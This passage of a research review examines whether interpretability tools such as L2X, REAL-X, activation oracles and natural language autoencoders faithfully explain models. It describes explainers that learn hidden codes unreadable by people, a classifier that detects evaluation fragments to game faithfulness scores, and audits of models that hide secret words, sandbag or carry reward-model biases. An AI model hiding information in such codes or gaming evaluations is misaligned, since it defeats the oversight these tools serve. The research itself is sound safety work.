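A predictor trained on random parts of the pictures would not learn this code. It would receive the left corner as often with dogs as with cats, so it could only guess and would be right 50% of the time.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues found that L2X does much the same with real data. They trained it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and let it show its predictor only one of the 784 pixels in each picture. The predictor still identified the right digit 96.0% of the time, although one pixel provides almost no information about the digit.

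They also prove that joint training favours such codes when the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes. Under these conditions, the best possible solution never selects more than one feature. The proof counts the messages a selector can send. A selector that shows one of 784 pixels can send 784 different messages, and it needs only ten, one for each digit. The loss increases with each selected feature, so a one-pixel code has a lower loss than a faithful explanation that needs twenty pixels.

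A slightly larger selection can also encode how certain the answer is. There are 307,721 ways to select at most two of 784 pixels, and the predictor can learn a different set of class probabilities for each.

Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. An abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, means a heart scan is the best guide, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. The selector can use the troponin level to show the predictor only the scan or only the X-ray. The predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives, so showing the result as well would increase the penalty without improving the prediction.

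### Training and testing on random subsets

Jethani and colleagues designed REAL-X to prevent this. Its predictor learns only from random selections, in which each feature has a 50% chance of being visible. The selector then learns to choose features that help this predictor. Because the predictor never learns from the selector's choices, it cannot learn to infer the answer from which features the selector chose.

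EVAL-X uses the same idea as a test. It is a separate predictor, also trained on random selections, and researchers give it the features that a finished selector has chosen. If accuracy collapses, the original predictor was probably relying on a code. These are the results for MNIST, where a predictor with access to the whole picture was right 97.8% of the time:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
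|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy fell almost to the 10% expected from guessing. BASE-X is the most informative comparison because it differs from REAL-X only in that its selector and predictor are trained together. BASE-X scored 56.9% and REAL-X scored 86.7%, which is good evidence that joint training causes much of the problem.

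On artificial data, REAL-X always selected the feature that determined which others mattered, while the jointly trained methods selected it in 24–62% of cases. However, on one of these datasets, 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

They also tested the methods on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X scored 75.0% with its own predictor but 54.0% with EVAL-X. INVASE and BASE-X scored 52.3% and 51.7% with EVAL-X, so all three were close to guessing. REAL-X did better. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions contained enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. The radiologists' preference for REAL-X shows that its selections were plausible, but it can't show that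 they were faithful to any classifier.

EVAL-X also gives REAL-X an advantage, because it trains the same way as REAL-X's predictor. And it may be unreliable for very small selections. If each of 784 pixels has a 50% chance of being visible, nearly every training picture shows between 350 and 434 of them, so EVAL-X practically never trains on a picture with one visible pixel. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against 2,048 separate models, one for every possible selection, and the scores were close. But their data had only 11 features, so small selections came up regularly in training.

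### A formal definition

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned the idea into a statistical test. Let *v* be the set of features that the selector chose and *a* their values. An explanation encodes if, for some selections that actually occur:

P(label | features in *v* equal *a*, and the selector chose *v*) ≠ P(label | features in *v* equal *a*)

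In the example with cats and dogs, the probability of "cat" is 0.5 given only that the left corner is white, but rises to 1 given that the selector chose that corner. The choice therefore carries information that the corner doesn't contain. If an explanation doesn't encode, everything it reveals about the label is in the values the user can see.

Puli and colleagues use the definition to find out which evaluation methods can detect encoding. In one example, three fair coins, *a*, *b* and *c*, determine a label. If *c* is heads, the label matches *a* 90% of the time. If *c* is tails, it matches *b* 90% of the time. An explanation could show only the coin that matters, *a* or *b*, and leave out *c*. This is encoding, because a user who sees only *a* can predict the label with 70% accuracy, while one who also knows that *a* was selected because *c* was heads can reach 90%.

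The existing methods ROAR and FRESH hide the highlighted features and measure how well a model can predict the label from the rest. Both give this explanation a perfect score. When *c* is heads and *a* is hidden, *b* and *c* provide no information about the label.

EVAL-X does better. Its score here is the average logarithm of the probability that an ideal evaluator gives to the true label, so 0 is perfect and −0.69 is no better than a guess between two labels. STRIPE-X, which Puli and colleagues propose as an improvement, subtracts a penalty from this score. The penalty measures how much the selector's choice reveals about the label beyond the visible values, multiplied by a weight, which they set to 20. Applying their formulas to the three coins gives these scores:

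| What the explanation shows | Does it encode? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c*, and whichever of *a* and *b* matters | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only whichever of *a* and *b* matters | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always *a* | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always *c* | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

An explanation that doesn't encode gets the best EVAL-X score, and Puli and colleagues prove that this always holds. But if only one coin may be shown, the explanation in the first row is no longer allowed, and the encoding explanation scores best. REAL-X has the same problem, because its selector learns from a predictor of the same kind. Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one of four patches in pictures where the colour of other patches determined which animal counted. On every picture, it showed the relevant animal and left out the colour. STRIPE-X detected this.

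Language models can leave out the same kind of information. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to judge invented remarks about a day and a film, and to list every word it had relied on. Some remarks ended with an instruction to swap the two adjectives. In more than 70% of cases, Llama listed the adjective that described the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective that was.

I am less convinced that STRIPE-X ranks explanations in the right order for users. It ranks "always *a*" above showing whichever coin matters, even though *a* is irrelevant half the time. Someone who has room for only one feature might reasonably choose to see the coin that matters, as long as they know that something else determined which coin was shown. An explanation that shows only a blank corner and one that shows a heart scan but omits the troponin result both count as encoding, but only the heart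 scan is useful to a doctor.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reports two simple encoding schemes that get optimal scores on EVAL-X. This appears to conflict with the proof about EVAL-X, but both results can be right, because the paper discusses scores based on accuracy and ranking, while the proof applies to the logarithm of the probability. Suppose that 70% of film reviews containing the word "terrible" are negative. A selector that has already classified a review as negative can show "terrible", even if the word describes the weather. The evaluator then predicts "negative", which counts as fully correct, but its probability of 0.7 gives a logarithmic score of −0.36 rather than the maximum of 0. Researchers who use EVAL-X should therefore report the logarithmic score.

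### Filling in what the selector hides

*Explainability as statistical inference* treats the dispute as a problem of missing data. It shows that L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and the beer-review model all maximize the same kind of likelihood, and differ mainly in how they choose features, limit the number chosen and replace the hidden ones. It identifies the replacement as the critical part. All four usually replace hidden features with a constant such as zero or, for text, leave the words out, so the predictor can detect exactly where the selector removed features.

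The paper's solution is to fill the gaps with realistic values, drawn at random several times, and to average the predictions. In the example with cats and dogs, the predictor would receive a complete picture with white corners and an animal that the filling-in process had made up. Nothing in the picture would show which corner the selector had chosen, so the code would be useless and the average prediction would be about 50%, as it should be.

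The paper tested this on pictures of an MNIST digit next to an item of clothing. Only the digit determined the label, so any pixel selected on the clothing side was a mistake. With about 10% of the pixels selected, realistic filling led to fewer mistakes than the constant filling of L2X, INVASE or REAL-X. But on photographs of smiling faces, the methods did about equally well.

The paper also criticises REAL-X for replacing hidden features with a constant, because the predictor then has to learn a function with sudden jumps, which is difficult for a neural network. If the predictor learns this function badly, training on random subsets no longer guarantees meaningful selections. Jethani and colleagues recommend a constant that never occurs in the data, but results on artificial data got much worse when the constant was far outside the normal range.

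These experiments show that filling can weaken a code even when the selector and predictor are trained together, which encourages one. They didn't test filling on a frozen backbone.

### Masks for a frozen backbone

A learned code can arise even when the backbone is frozen, because a different network may be the one learning from the masked inputs. L2X can explain a frozen model, but *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that it implicitly trains a surrogate to match that model's predictions. The surrogate learns together with the selector, so it can learn to reproduce the model's answer of "cat" from blank corners, even if the model itself recognises cats by their ears.

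T-TAME, P-TAME and Dabkowski and Gal's masking model avoid this, because the backbone that classifies the masked picture is frozen and can't learn that the left corner means "cat". But the explainer can still learn which masks produce the required answer, and the backbone usually hasn't been trained on pictures with large parts missing. For example, a mask could leave a bright cat-shaped patch of wall visible against black, which the backbone might classify as a cat. Even T-TAME's coarse grid for ResNet-50 wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because it has as many cells as an MNIST picture has pixels, enough to draw a legible digit.

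REAL-X's results suggest that a selector can exploit even a predictor that never trains on the selector's choices. REAL-X's accuracy on MNIST was 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X, although both predictors had trained on random selections. The selector had probably learned quirks of the predictor it trained against. The seven-point gap is much smaller than L2X's 85 points, so preventing a shared code removes most of the problem.

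Another experiment by Hsia and colleagues shows that a network's response to fragments need not reflect its normal behaviour. They added a detector to a classifier of film reviews. The classifier answered as usual for whole reviews, but when the detector recognised a fragment from a faithfulness test, the program returned whatever probability would improve the score. The test measured how far confidence fell when the highlighted words were removed. The score rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for highlights based on attention, and from 0.01 to 0.65 for random highlights. The predictions and highlights for whole reviews stayed the same. Ordinary backbones don't contain such a detector, but their responses to black or blank regions are also largely a side effect of training on something else.

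A smoothness penalty helps because many of the patterns that exploit a backbone need fine detail or sharp edges. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) explains that training on many inputs also helps, because a pattern that exploits the backbone on one text usually doesn't work on the next. A network that has to explain thousands of texts therefore mainly learns what they have in common.

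There is some good evidence that training an explainer on many inputs helps remove quirks that work only on single inputs. MaRC, an earlier method, searches for a smooth mask separately for each text. On film reviews, removing the words that MaRC ranked highest lowered the classifier's probability for the correct class by an average of 0.478. The average drop was larger, 0.652, when the words were ranked by a network trained only to imitate MaRC's masks. On abstracts of scientific papers, the improvement was smaller, from 0.459 to 0.503. But training on many inputs can't remove a quirk that works for a whole class. A trained explainer might even learn such a quirk more easily, because it would work on many of the training inputs.

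Brinner and Zarrieß also trained a single transformer to classify complete texts and to mark the words that support each class. The marked words go back through the same transformer, but this second pass doesn't train it to classify them better. On film reviews, removing the highest-ranked words lowered the probability by 0.851, compared with 0.210 for a standard selector and predictor. The transformer's classification score was 0.975, slightly above the ordinary classifier's 0.965.

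The comparison with a post hoc method is closer. Shapley values calculated by sampling for the ordinary classifier reached 0.827 on the same test, but took hundreds of runs per text. Brinner and Zarrieß's design prevents the classifier from learning a code from masked texts, and they say it completely avoids the problem of a selector that dictates the label. However, the masks are still trained on the classifier's responses to unnatural inputs, which they acknowledge can produce artefacts.

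Realistic filling deals with those inputs more directly. It removes the black regions and their outlines, so the backbone receives something close to what it trained on, and nobody has to change or replace the backbone. But the filling can restore the evidence that the mask was supposed to hide, such as a metal marker that always appears with a dark background. It also requires running the backbone several times for each mask.

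Developers can instead use a surrogate like FastSHAP's, which can't learn a code for the same reason that REAL-X's predictor can't. But the explanation then describes the surrogate, so it will be wrong about the backbone wherever the two rely on different features. For a frozen backbone, I would therefore try realistic filling first if a good generator exists for the type of data.

An explainer can still highlight real evidence that the classifier didn't need. If a frozen classifier labels a review negative because the film was "not great", an explainer can highlight "terrible" from a sentence about the weather, and the classifier will predict "negative" from that word with even more confidence. Deleting "terrible" from the full review would expose the mistake, because the classifier would still label the review negative. Some selector–predictor systems use a similar check during training,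 in which a second predictor tries to recover the label from the unselected words. T-TAME and P-TAME have no such check, so developers have to run the deletion test afterwards.

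## Whether a verbalizer reports the model or only the input

A selector can classify a picture itself and pass off the result as an explanation of another network. A verbalizer can do something similar, because it is a capable language model and may produce a plausible description without learning anything about the target model. Suppose that a target model reads "My name is Maria Silva", and a verbalizer that receives its activations answers that Maria comes from Brazil. The answer could have at least three sources:

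- **The target's knowledge.** The target may have learned that this particular Maria comes from Brazil, and its activations may encode that fact.
- **The input text.** The activations may encode the words that the target has just read, including the name. Recovering the text from activations is called text inversion.
- **The verbalizer's own knowledge.** The verbalizer may have learned in its own training that many people called Maria Silva are Brazilian.

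A verbalizer can also combine text inversion with its own knowledge, by recovering the name from the activations and then guessing the country. The user could have learned just as much by showing the text to another language model.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if people can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. In their experiments, they test whether verbalizers can report facts that are missing from both the input text and the verbalizer's own knowledge. This standard is slightly weaker because it includes facts the model would reveal when asked.

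### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues began with six sets of factual questions that earlier researchers had used to evaluate verbalizers. They tested Patchscopes, which needs no training, and a verbalizer trained on Pan and colleagues' LatentQA data. The target and the verbalizer both started as copies of Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of Llama the original text and the question but no activations. If the questions required information from inside the target, this copy should have done worse.

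A verbalizer doesn't see the original text, so the researchers also checked whether it could get the text from the activations. They trained another model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from the activations it produces, then had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the rebuilt text. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Question | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes | Original text only | Rebuilt text only |
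|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A food's country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| A product's company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On average, the trained verbalizer did no better than a model that only read the text. With Ministral 8B in place of Llama, it did worse, scoring 0.61 to the text-only model's 0.68. Patchscopes did much worse with both models, even though it produced an answer for every layer of the verbalizer and counted as correct if any of them was right. Text rebuilt from the activations was about as useful as the original, so the activations contained enough of the text to answer from.

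These results show that a verbalizer could get its score by text inversion, but not that it did. The target and the verbalizer had nearly the same knowledge, so a verbalizer that faithfully reported what the target knew about currencies would have got a similar score, and the questions can't distinguish faithful reporting from text inversion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in the five tests they used to track how informative their natural language autoencoders (NLAs) became. A language model that read the full text would probably do well on all five.

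Text inversion is a particular concern for activation oracles, because much of their training consists of predicting the tokens near an activation. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, tested the public oracles for Qwen3 and concluded that many of their apparent successes came from paraphrasing nearby text. Other answers were too vague to disprove. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes training data designed so that an oracle can't get the right answer by text inversion. Training on this data made the oracles' answers somewhat less vague and more accurate.

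NLAs sometimes copy sentences from the input too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an NLA can't copy everything, because its descriptions are shorter than many of the texts it trains on. But a verbalizer can make a good guess from only part of the text, and in the Maria Silva example two words are enough.

### Facts that only one of the models knows

A better test gives the target knowledge that the verbalizer lacks. For this purpose, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a collection of fictional people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They fine-tuned the target on biographies of these people and interviews with them, but did not show this material to the verbalizer. The verbalizer then answered questions about a person from the target's activations. The text that produced those activations didn't contain the answer,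 so text inversion could recover at most the person's name.

In the first version of PersonaQA, people's details matched their names, so someone with a Brazilian name might well come from Brazil. The trained verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the details among the people before fine-tuning the target. If the verbalizer were reporting what the target had learned, the shuffling should have made little difference, but its accuracy for countries fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original details, which it could guess from the names, better than they matched the shuffled details the target had learned.

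The third version used made-up names and details. The trained verbalizer and Patchscopes both scored 0.00 on all six questions.

The researchers then created a larger set of invented people and taught their details to the verbalizer as well. Finally, they used a target that had never learned about these people. A verbalizer that reported only the target's knowledge would have scored zero on this last test.

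| Which model had learned about the invented people | Where a correct answer could come from | Trained verbalizer's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target | The target's knowledge | 0.00 |
| Both models | Either model's knowledge | 0.24 |
| Only the verbalizer | The verbalizer's knowledge | 0.27 |

The verbalizer did about as well when the target had learned none of the facts as when it had learned them. Some of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses, because each question in the last two tests had at most ten possible answers. But even a lucky guess attributes to the target a fact it hadn't learned.

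The score of zero may exaggerate the problem. The correct answers in that test were invented, so a verbalizer might have detected that the target associated a person with some unusual food and still been unable to name the food. The shuffled version avoids this difficulty by using real foods and countries, and the trained verbalizer still averaged less than 4% on it.

More seriously, the activations may not have contained the answers at all. When Li and colleagues trained a simple linear probe on the target's activations in the larger set, it scored only 0.18 to 0.38, depending on the question. A model that has just read a name may not retrieve the person's favourite drink until someone asks about drinks. If so, even a faithful verbalizer could not find the drink in those activations.

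Karvonen and colleagues got better results with the invented biographies described earlier, their own shuffled version of PersonaQA. Their oracles had much broader training but had learned only from models that had never seen the biographies, and shuffling had made the names useless as clues. Oracle training still improved results for the open models, which is good evidence that some answers came from the target model. For Claude Haiku 3.5, broader training made no clear difference, so the higher score for Haiku may reflect how it had learned the biographies.

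### The same text read by different models

Researchers can rule out text inversion more cleanly by changing the target while keeping the text and the verbalizer the same. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues did this with four open models, the largest being Llama 3.3 70B, in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). They fine-tuned three copies of each model to play Taboo, each with a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). They then described the copies' activations using NLAs trained on the original models.

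The three copies of each original model received the same prompts, which asked for the secret word but didn't contain it. The descriptions named a copy's own secret word at 12–25% of token positions in these prompts and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. At one token in one prompt, for example, the NLA for Gemma 3 12B described the moon for one copy, a ship for another and snow for the third.

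The text and the verbalizer's knowledge were the same for all three copies, so the information behind these differences must have come from the targets' activations. Anthropic's steering experiment on test awareness used similar logic.

These findings are compatible with the failures on PersonaQA. "Moon" is an ordinary word that the verbalizer had already learned, and fine-tuning had made it relevant to almost everything the target did in the game. It was probably encoded much more strongly in the activations than one person's favourite food among hundreds of biographical details.

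The Taboo result also traces only part of each description to the target model. For the "moon" copy, the verbalizer described the text as educational material with trivia or word puzzles about the moon. The moon came from the target, but the educational setting could have come from the prompt or from the verbalizer's own tendencies. The quoted description also didn't mention that the model was hiding a word, which is what an auditor would most want to know.

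### Blind spots and leading questions

A verbalizer can also fail to report information that it has received. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, expected that an oracle trained on a particular model's activations would become especially good at finding that model's secret. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with one of five secret words, then trained oracles on the activations of different versions. The clearest results came from models that had trained only on the game and gave helpful hints:

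| Activations used to train the oracle | Named the exact secret word | Named the word or something close to it |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle trained on the word "leaf" became worse at reporting "leaf" specifically. To check this, Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned one model with two secret words, "leaf" and "moon". The "leaf" oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", while the "moon" oracle did the reverse. The word an oracle fails to report therefore depends on the oracle's training, not on the model it examines.

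A likely reason is that training encouraged the oracle to ignore the secret word, because the word was always present but hardly ever helped to answer the training questions. Those questions were the same for every oracle and covered other things, such as whether a film review was positive.

The word was still present inside the oracle. A linear probe on one of the oracle's late layers picked the right one of the five words far more often than chance. The probe result alone is not conclusive, because each fine-tuned model may leave other traces in its activations that the probe could recognise. But when Bersia and Gaintseva removed the changes that oracle training had made to layers 18–23, the probability of the secret word partly recovered. The oracle had apparently learned not to pass the word on to its output.

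This matters because developers often train a verbalizer on the model they want to examine. The NLA that helped auditors find the misaligned Haiku's knowledge of reward-model biases even started as a copy of that model, so training on the audited model doesn't always hide its secret. An NLA might still omit something that is always present, because its reconstructor can learn to add any constant part of the activations without a description, and training then doesn't reward the verbalizer for mentioning it. Where possible, it seems safer to use a second verbalizer trained on an earlier version of the model. Torrielli and colleagues' results suggest that this can work without retraining.

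An oracle's answer also depends on the wording of the question, which accounts for the shifts of about ten percentage points in Anthropic's tests. In one test, the oracle had to identify why a model was deliberately giving poor answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could give the oracle the same activations and ask either "Why did the assistant answer with this?" or whether the assistant had answered that way out of ethical concern.

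An open question doesn't suggest an answer, but it leaves more room for confabulation. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle generated a made-up story about choosing a memorable brand name. Getting the same answer to several differently worded questions is better evidence, although the verbalizer could still be repeating a guess.

### Whether a model explains itself best

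A verbalizer's own knowledge would be less of a problem if it matched the target's, which is an argument for using a copy of the target. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether a language model can explain itself better than other models can explain it. They kept the target frozen and fine-tuned either a copy of it or a different model to explain it.

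In their main experiment, the explainers described features of Llama 3.1 8B that a sparse autoencoder had found. One score measures how closely the descriptions match reference descriptions. The other measures how well the explainers describe whole activations, which they had not trained on. Another model uses the description to predict how strongly the activation's pattern appears in various texts, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths, multiplied by 100.

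| Explainer | Match with reference descriptions | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without explanation training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B explained itself much better than Qwen explained it, and also better than the larger and more capable Llama 3.1 70B did. But the older Llama 3 8B explained it just as well. That model has the same architecture and very similar activations, so the advantage seems to come from similarity rather than from being the same model. The result for Llama 3.1 70B supports this. Its score in the table is for a version that first learned to convert the smaller model's activations into its own format. Without this step, it scored only 12.6 on whole activations.

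An experiment with Gemma 2 9B supports the same point. The instruction-tuned version described the original model's features better than the original did, scoring 57.1 against 43.5. Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.5.

Poor compatibility may also explain why Ministral scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six sets of factual questions when Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained it to verbalize Llama's activations. Using a different model is appealing because it would keep the verbalizer's knowledge separate from the target's, but so far it makes the activations much harder to read.

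Li, Guo and colleagues also trained explainers to predict the results of experiments on a model. In one task, the researchers replaced some of Qwen3-8B's activations with those from a different sentence, and the explainer had to predict the new output. The Qwen explainer predicted it exactly in 64.0% of cases, compared with 54.1% for the Llama explainer. But a version of the Qwen explainer that never received the replacement activation was right 59.9% of the time. Most of the Qwen explainer's success therefore came from the text and from its tendency to answer as Qwen3-8B would.

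In another task, the explainers received no activations. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer had to predict what Qwen would have answered without the hint. After training, the Qwen explainer was right 83.4% of the time and the Llama explainer 58.1%. When Llama was the target, the Llama explainer was right 63.8% of the time and the Qwen explainer 56.7%, so each model predicted itself better than the other model did.

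This is encouraging, because Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs made little progress on a similar question about the same Qwen model. Training an explainer on the results of experiments may work better than hoping an activation's description will contain the answer, although the two tasks were not identical.

When a verbalizer closely resembles the target model, its own knowledge is a useful guide to the target's behaviour, but that knowledge is least reliable where the two models differ. For example, a copy of the original model may correctly predict most of a fine-tuned model's answers but miss the one behaviour that fine-tuning introduced, which could be what an auditor is looking for.

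### What larger models could change

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained only models with about 8 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that the results may change with size, though it isn't obvious in which direction. A larger target might encode facts more clearly, as the result for Claude Haiku 3.5 might suggest. But a larger verbalizer also has learned more facts and makes more accurate guesses, so its mistakes could become both rarer and more convincing.

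The evidence on blind spots is narrower still, since it comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and five words. The effect was also weaker for models that had learned to refuse questions about their secret, partly because every oracle did worse on those models. Nobody knows whether a verbalizer would develop a similar blind spot for a trait that a frontier model acquired gradually, such as a tendency to flatter users.

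Most of these tests also have one-word answers, such as a sport, a secret word or the letter of a multiple-choice option. Researchers can plant such facts in one copy of a model, leave them out of another and check the answers exactly. The claims that auditors care about most, such as that a model removed evidence to avoid detection, are longer and harder to plant. Correctly naming a word like "moon" is only weak evidence that a verbalizer would get a motive right.

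Auditors can still use the controls from these experiments. They can give the text and the question, without any activations, to the verbalizer's original model. If that model gives the same answer as the verbalizer, the verbalizer's answer adds little evidence about the target. They can also run an earlier version of the target on the same text and verbalize its activations. A claim that appears only for the newer version is more likely to reflect something that version learned. If the claim appears for both, the two versions may share the trait, or the verbalizer may have inferred it from the text.

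## Whether any score shows that a description is true

A high fraction of variance explained (FVE) does not show that the descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) are true. FVE measures how closely the activations rebuilt from the descriptions match the originals, and in practice a description can score well even if most of its claims are false.

### False claims during training

The easiest claims to check are those about the text the target model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to split NLA descriptions into claims and judge each one against the text. False claims remained about equally common throughout training, even though reconstructions kept improving.

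Vague claims were plausible more often than specific ones. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about people and other named things and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Many false claims were close to the truth. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real Korean chronicle that the text didn't name.

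When the researchers described the last ten tokens of each text, they also found that claims which recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. This is a useful rule of thumb, but a verbalizer can also repeat a word regardless of what it is describing, as the NLAs did when they mentioned "book" for every Taboo model.

They then deleted claims one at a time to see whether changes in reconstruction quality could reveal false ones. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the text hurt more than deleting an unrelated one, so related false claims still helped the reconstructor somewhat. The results were also too noisy to identify individual false claims. These tests all cover claims about the input text, so they don't show how often an NLA is wrong about a model's plans or motives.

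The trend was worse in smaller models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) repeated Anthropic's training method on three open models. Its combined index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so this doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes false claims. By the end of training, the text failed to support 78–84% of claims. The figure was 76–93% for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models.

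These descriptions were still informative. Another language model could use the released NLAs' descriptions to pick the true continuation of a text from ten options at least 96.6% of the time. In one example, the text said that Jonn Hart's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the NLA's description gave it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but a reader can still tell that the text is about somebody's real name, which can help in picking the continuation.

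The percentages may also overstate how often NLAs are wrong about activations. Lek and colleagues count a claim as unsupported if the text neither states nor implies it. The NLA for Opus 4.6 mentioned a rabbit before Claude had written the rhyme. That claim would probably have counted as unsupported, although it seems to have correctly described Claude's plan.

### Starting from false descriptions

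In 2026, researchers working with Qwen2.5-7B changed the guesses Claude writes for the warm start, to find out how much the guesses affect the finished NLA.

First, they added the same sentence to every guess: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 of about 780 rounds. They then had Claude weave affectionate metaphors about Carthage into its guesses. Reinforcement learning removed these almost as easily, and after 200 rounds only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned Carthage. Words that don't help the reconstructor take up space that other words could use, so dropping them can improve reconstruction.

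Finally, they asked Claude to make every statement in its guesses implausible. This NLA started far behind. After the warm start, its reconstructor reached an FVE of only 0.33 from Claude's false guesses, compared with 0.61 from ordinary ones. But it almost caught up:

| Claude's guesses in the warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
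| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuild activations about equally well, but one makes roughly ten times as many plausible claims as the other. The ordinary NLA's claims also became less plausible as its reconstructions improved. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites the comparison as evidence that training for reconstruction doesn't by itself select descriptions that people can accept as written.

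A few true words may account for most of the score. Claude almost always quoted the end of the text correctly, even when told to invent everything else, and the end of the text contributes most to the reconstruction. Suppose, for illustration, that the last few words account for 60% of the variation in activations, the genre for 10%, and names, dates and events for 30%. A description that gets the ending and genre right can then reach an FVE of 0.70 even if all its names, dates and events are invented. In a real experiment, an NLA whose warm start used only the last paragraph of Claude's guesses, which is about the final token, reached 0.67.

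False statements can also carry information if they vary with the text in a regular way. If Claude tends to invent one sort of story for recipes and another for legal documents, the reconstructor can learn which sort of story goes with which kind of text.

Qwen2.5-7B is small and the researchers used only 20,000 documents, so the numbers may not apply to larger models. Opus 4.6's claims were much more plausible, although different judges assessed the two models. But its FVE was lower, at 0.61, which is another reason not to use FVE to compare the truthfulness of NLAs.

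### Codes made of ordinary words

To test whether the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points in each description, paraphrased them or translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. It fell substantially when they rewrote descriptions to remove contradictions. They reasonably attribute this to lost information, but contradictory claims can't all be true, so some of that information was probably in false claims.

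Paraphrasing can expose a code that depends on exact wording or word order. It can't expose one that depends on meaning, because a paraphrase of a false sentence about recipes is still about recipes. Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can rule out such a code. A simplified version of the proof goes like this:

1. Take any NLA and choose a rule that swaps descriptions one for one. For example, the rule could exchange "reward" and "penalty" wherever they appear.
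2. Apply the rule to everything the verbalizer writes.
3. Reverse the rule just before the reconstructor reads the description.
4. The reconstructor now receives exactly the same words as before, so every rebuilt activation and the FVE are unchanged. But people who read the descriptions see "penalty" where they used to see "reward".

The proof shows that a misleading code is possible, but not that real NLAs have one. The warm start makes a complete swap unlikely because both networks first learn from ordinary English.

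Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that partial codes can arise without anyone encouraging them. The experiments used short stories and marketplace scenes made by filling in templates, so the right value for each slot was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false words. When Dingeto replaced it with a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still mattered. The false words had therefore acquired a meaning that only the original explainer and reconstructor shared.

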